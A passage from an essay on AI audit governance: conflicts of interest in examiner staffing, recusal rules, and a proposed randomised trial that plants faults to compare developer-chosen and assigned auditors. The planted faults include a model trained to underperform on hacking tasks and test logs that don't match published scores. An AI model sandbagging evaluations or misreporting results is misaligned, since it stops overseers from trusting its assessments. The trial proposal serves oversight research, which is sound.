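An examiner can also depend on the developer for staff and computing power, both of which Anthropic promised the government after the suspension of Fable 5. Such help makes a small agency more effective, but the Boeing case shows the danger when nobody at the agency can question what the developer's employees tell it.

CAISI hires from the industry, so excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove much of the available expertise. Exclusion can also become a political test, as when the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Recusal is more practical. A former Anthropic employee could examine OpenAI's models immediately but not Anthropic's for a year or two. The agency would also need its own budget for computing power and a legal right to demand a model, a right the European Commission already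 has.

### The trial that would settle it

Researchers could adapt the Gujarat experiment to AI audits. AI examiners often can't measure the truth directly, so the researchers would plant known faults. They might train a model to underperform on hacking tasks, remove a serious incident from a company's records, or give the examiner a test log that doesn't match the published score. The examiners would know that some audits contained planted faults, but not which ones.

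In a random half of the audits, the developer would choose and pay the examiner. In the other half, the examiner would be chosen by lottery and paid from a central fund. The organisers would also tell a random half of the examiners in each group that a second team would repeat their work. This design would separate the effect of changing who chooses and pays the examiner from the effect of repeat checks, two reforms that the Gujarat experiment combined. The main result would be the share of planted faults that appeared in the examiner's public report.

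Suppose examiners chosen by developers report 50% of planted faults and assigned examiners report 75%. With one planted fault per audit, the trial would need about 58 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five developers, each audited quarterly for each of four risks, would supply 80 audits a year. The trial would therefore take about a year and a half, and probably longer, because audits of the same company tend to have similar results.

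Developers might choose stricter examiners than usual if they knew researchers were watching. That would make the two groups look more alike, so only a large difference between them would be convincing. A trial on ordinary AI products, such as hiring tools, could recruit hundreds of companies and might attract less attention, but its results would apply less directly to frontier models.

The trial should also record how many faults each examiner found but left out of its public report. If assigned examiners found no more faults but published more of them, incentives would be the problem, and a lottery with pooled funding would be worth its cost. If both groups missed the same faults, spending on access, time and better tests would do more good.
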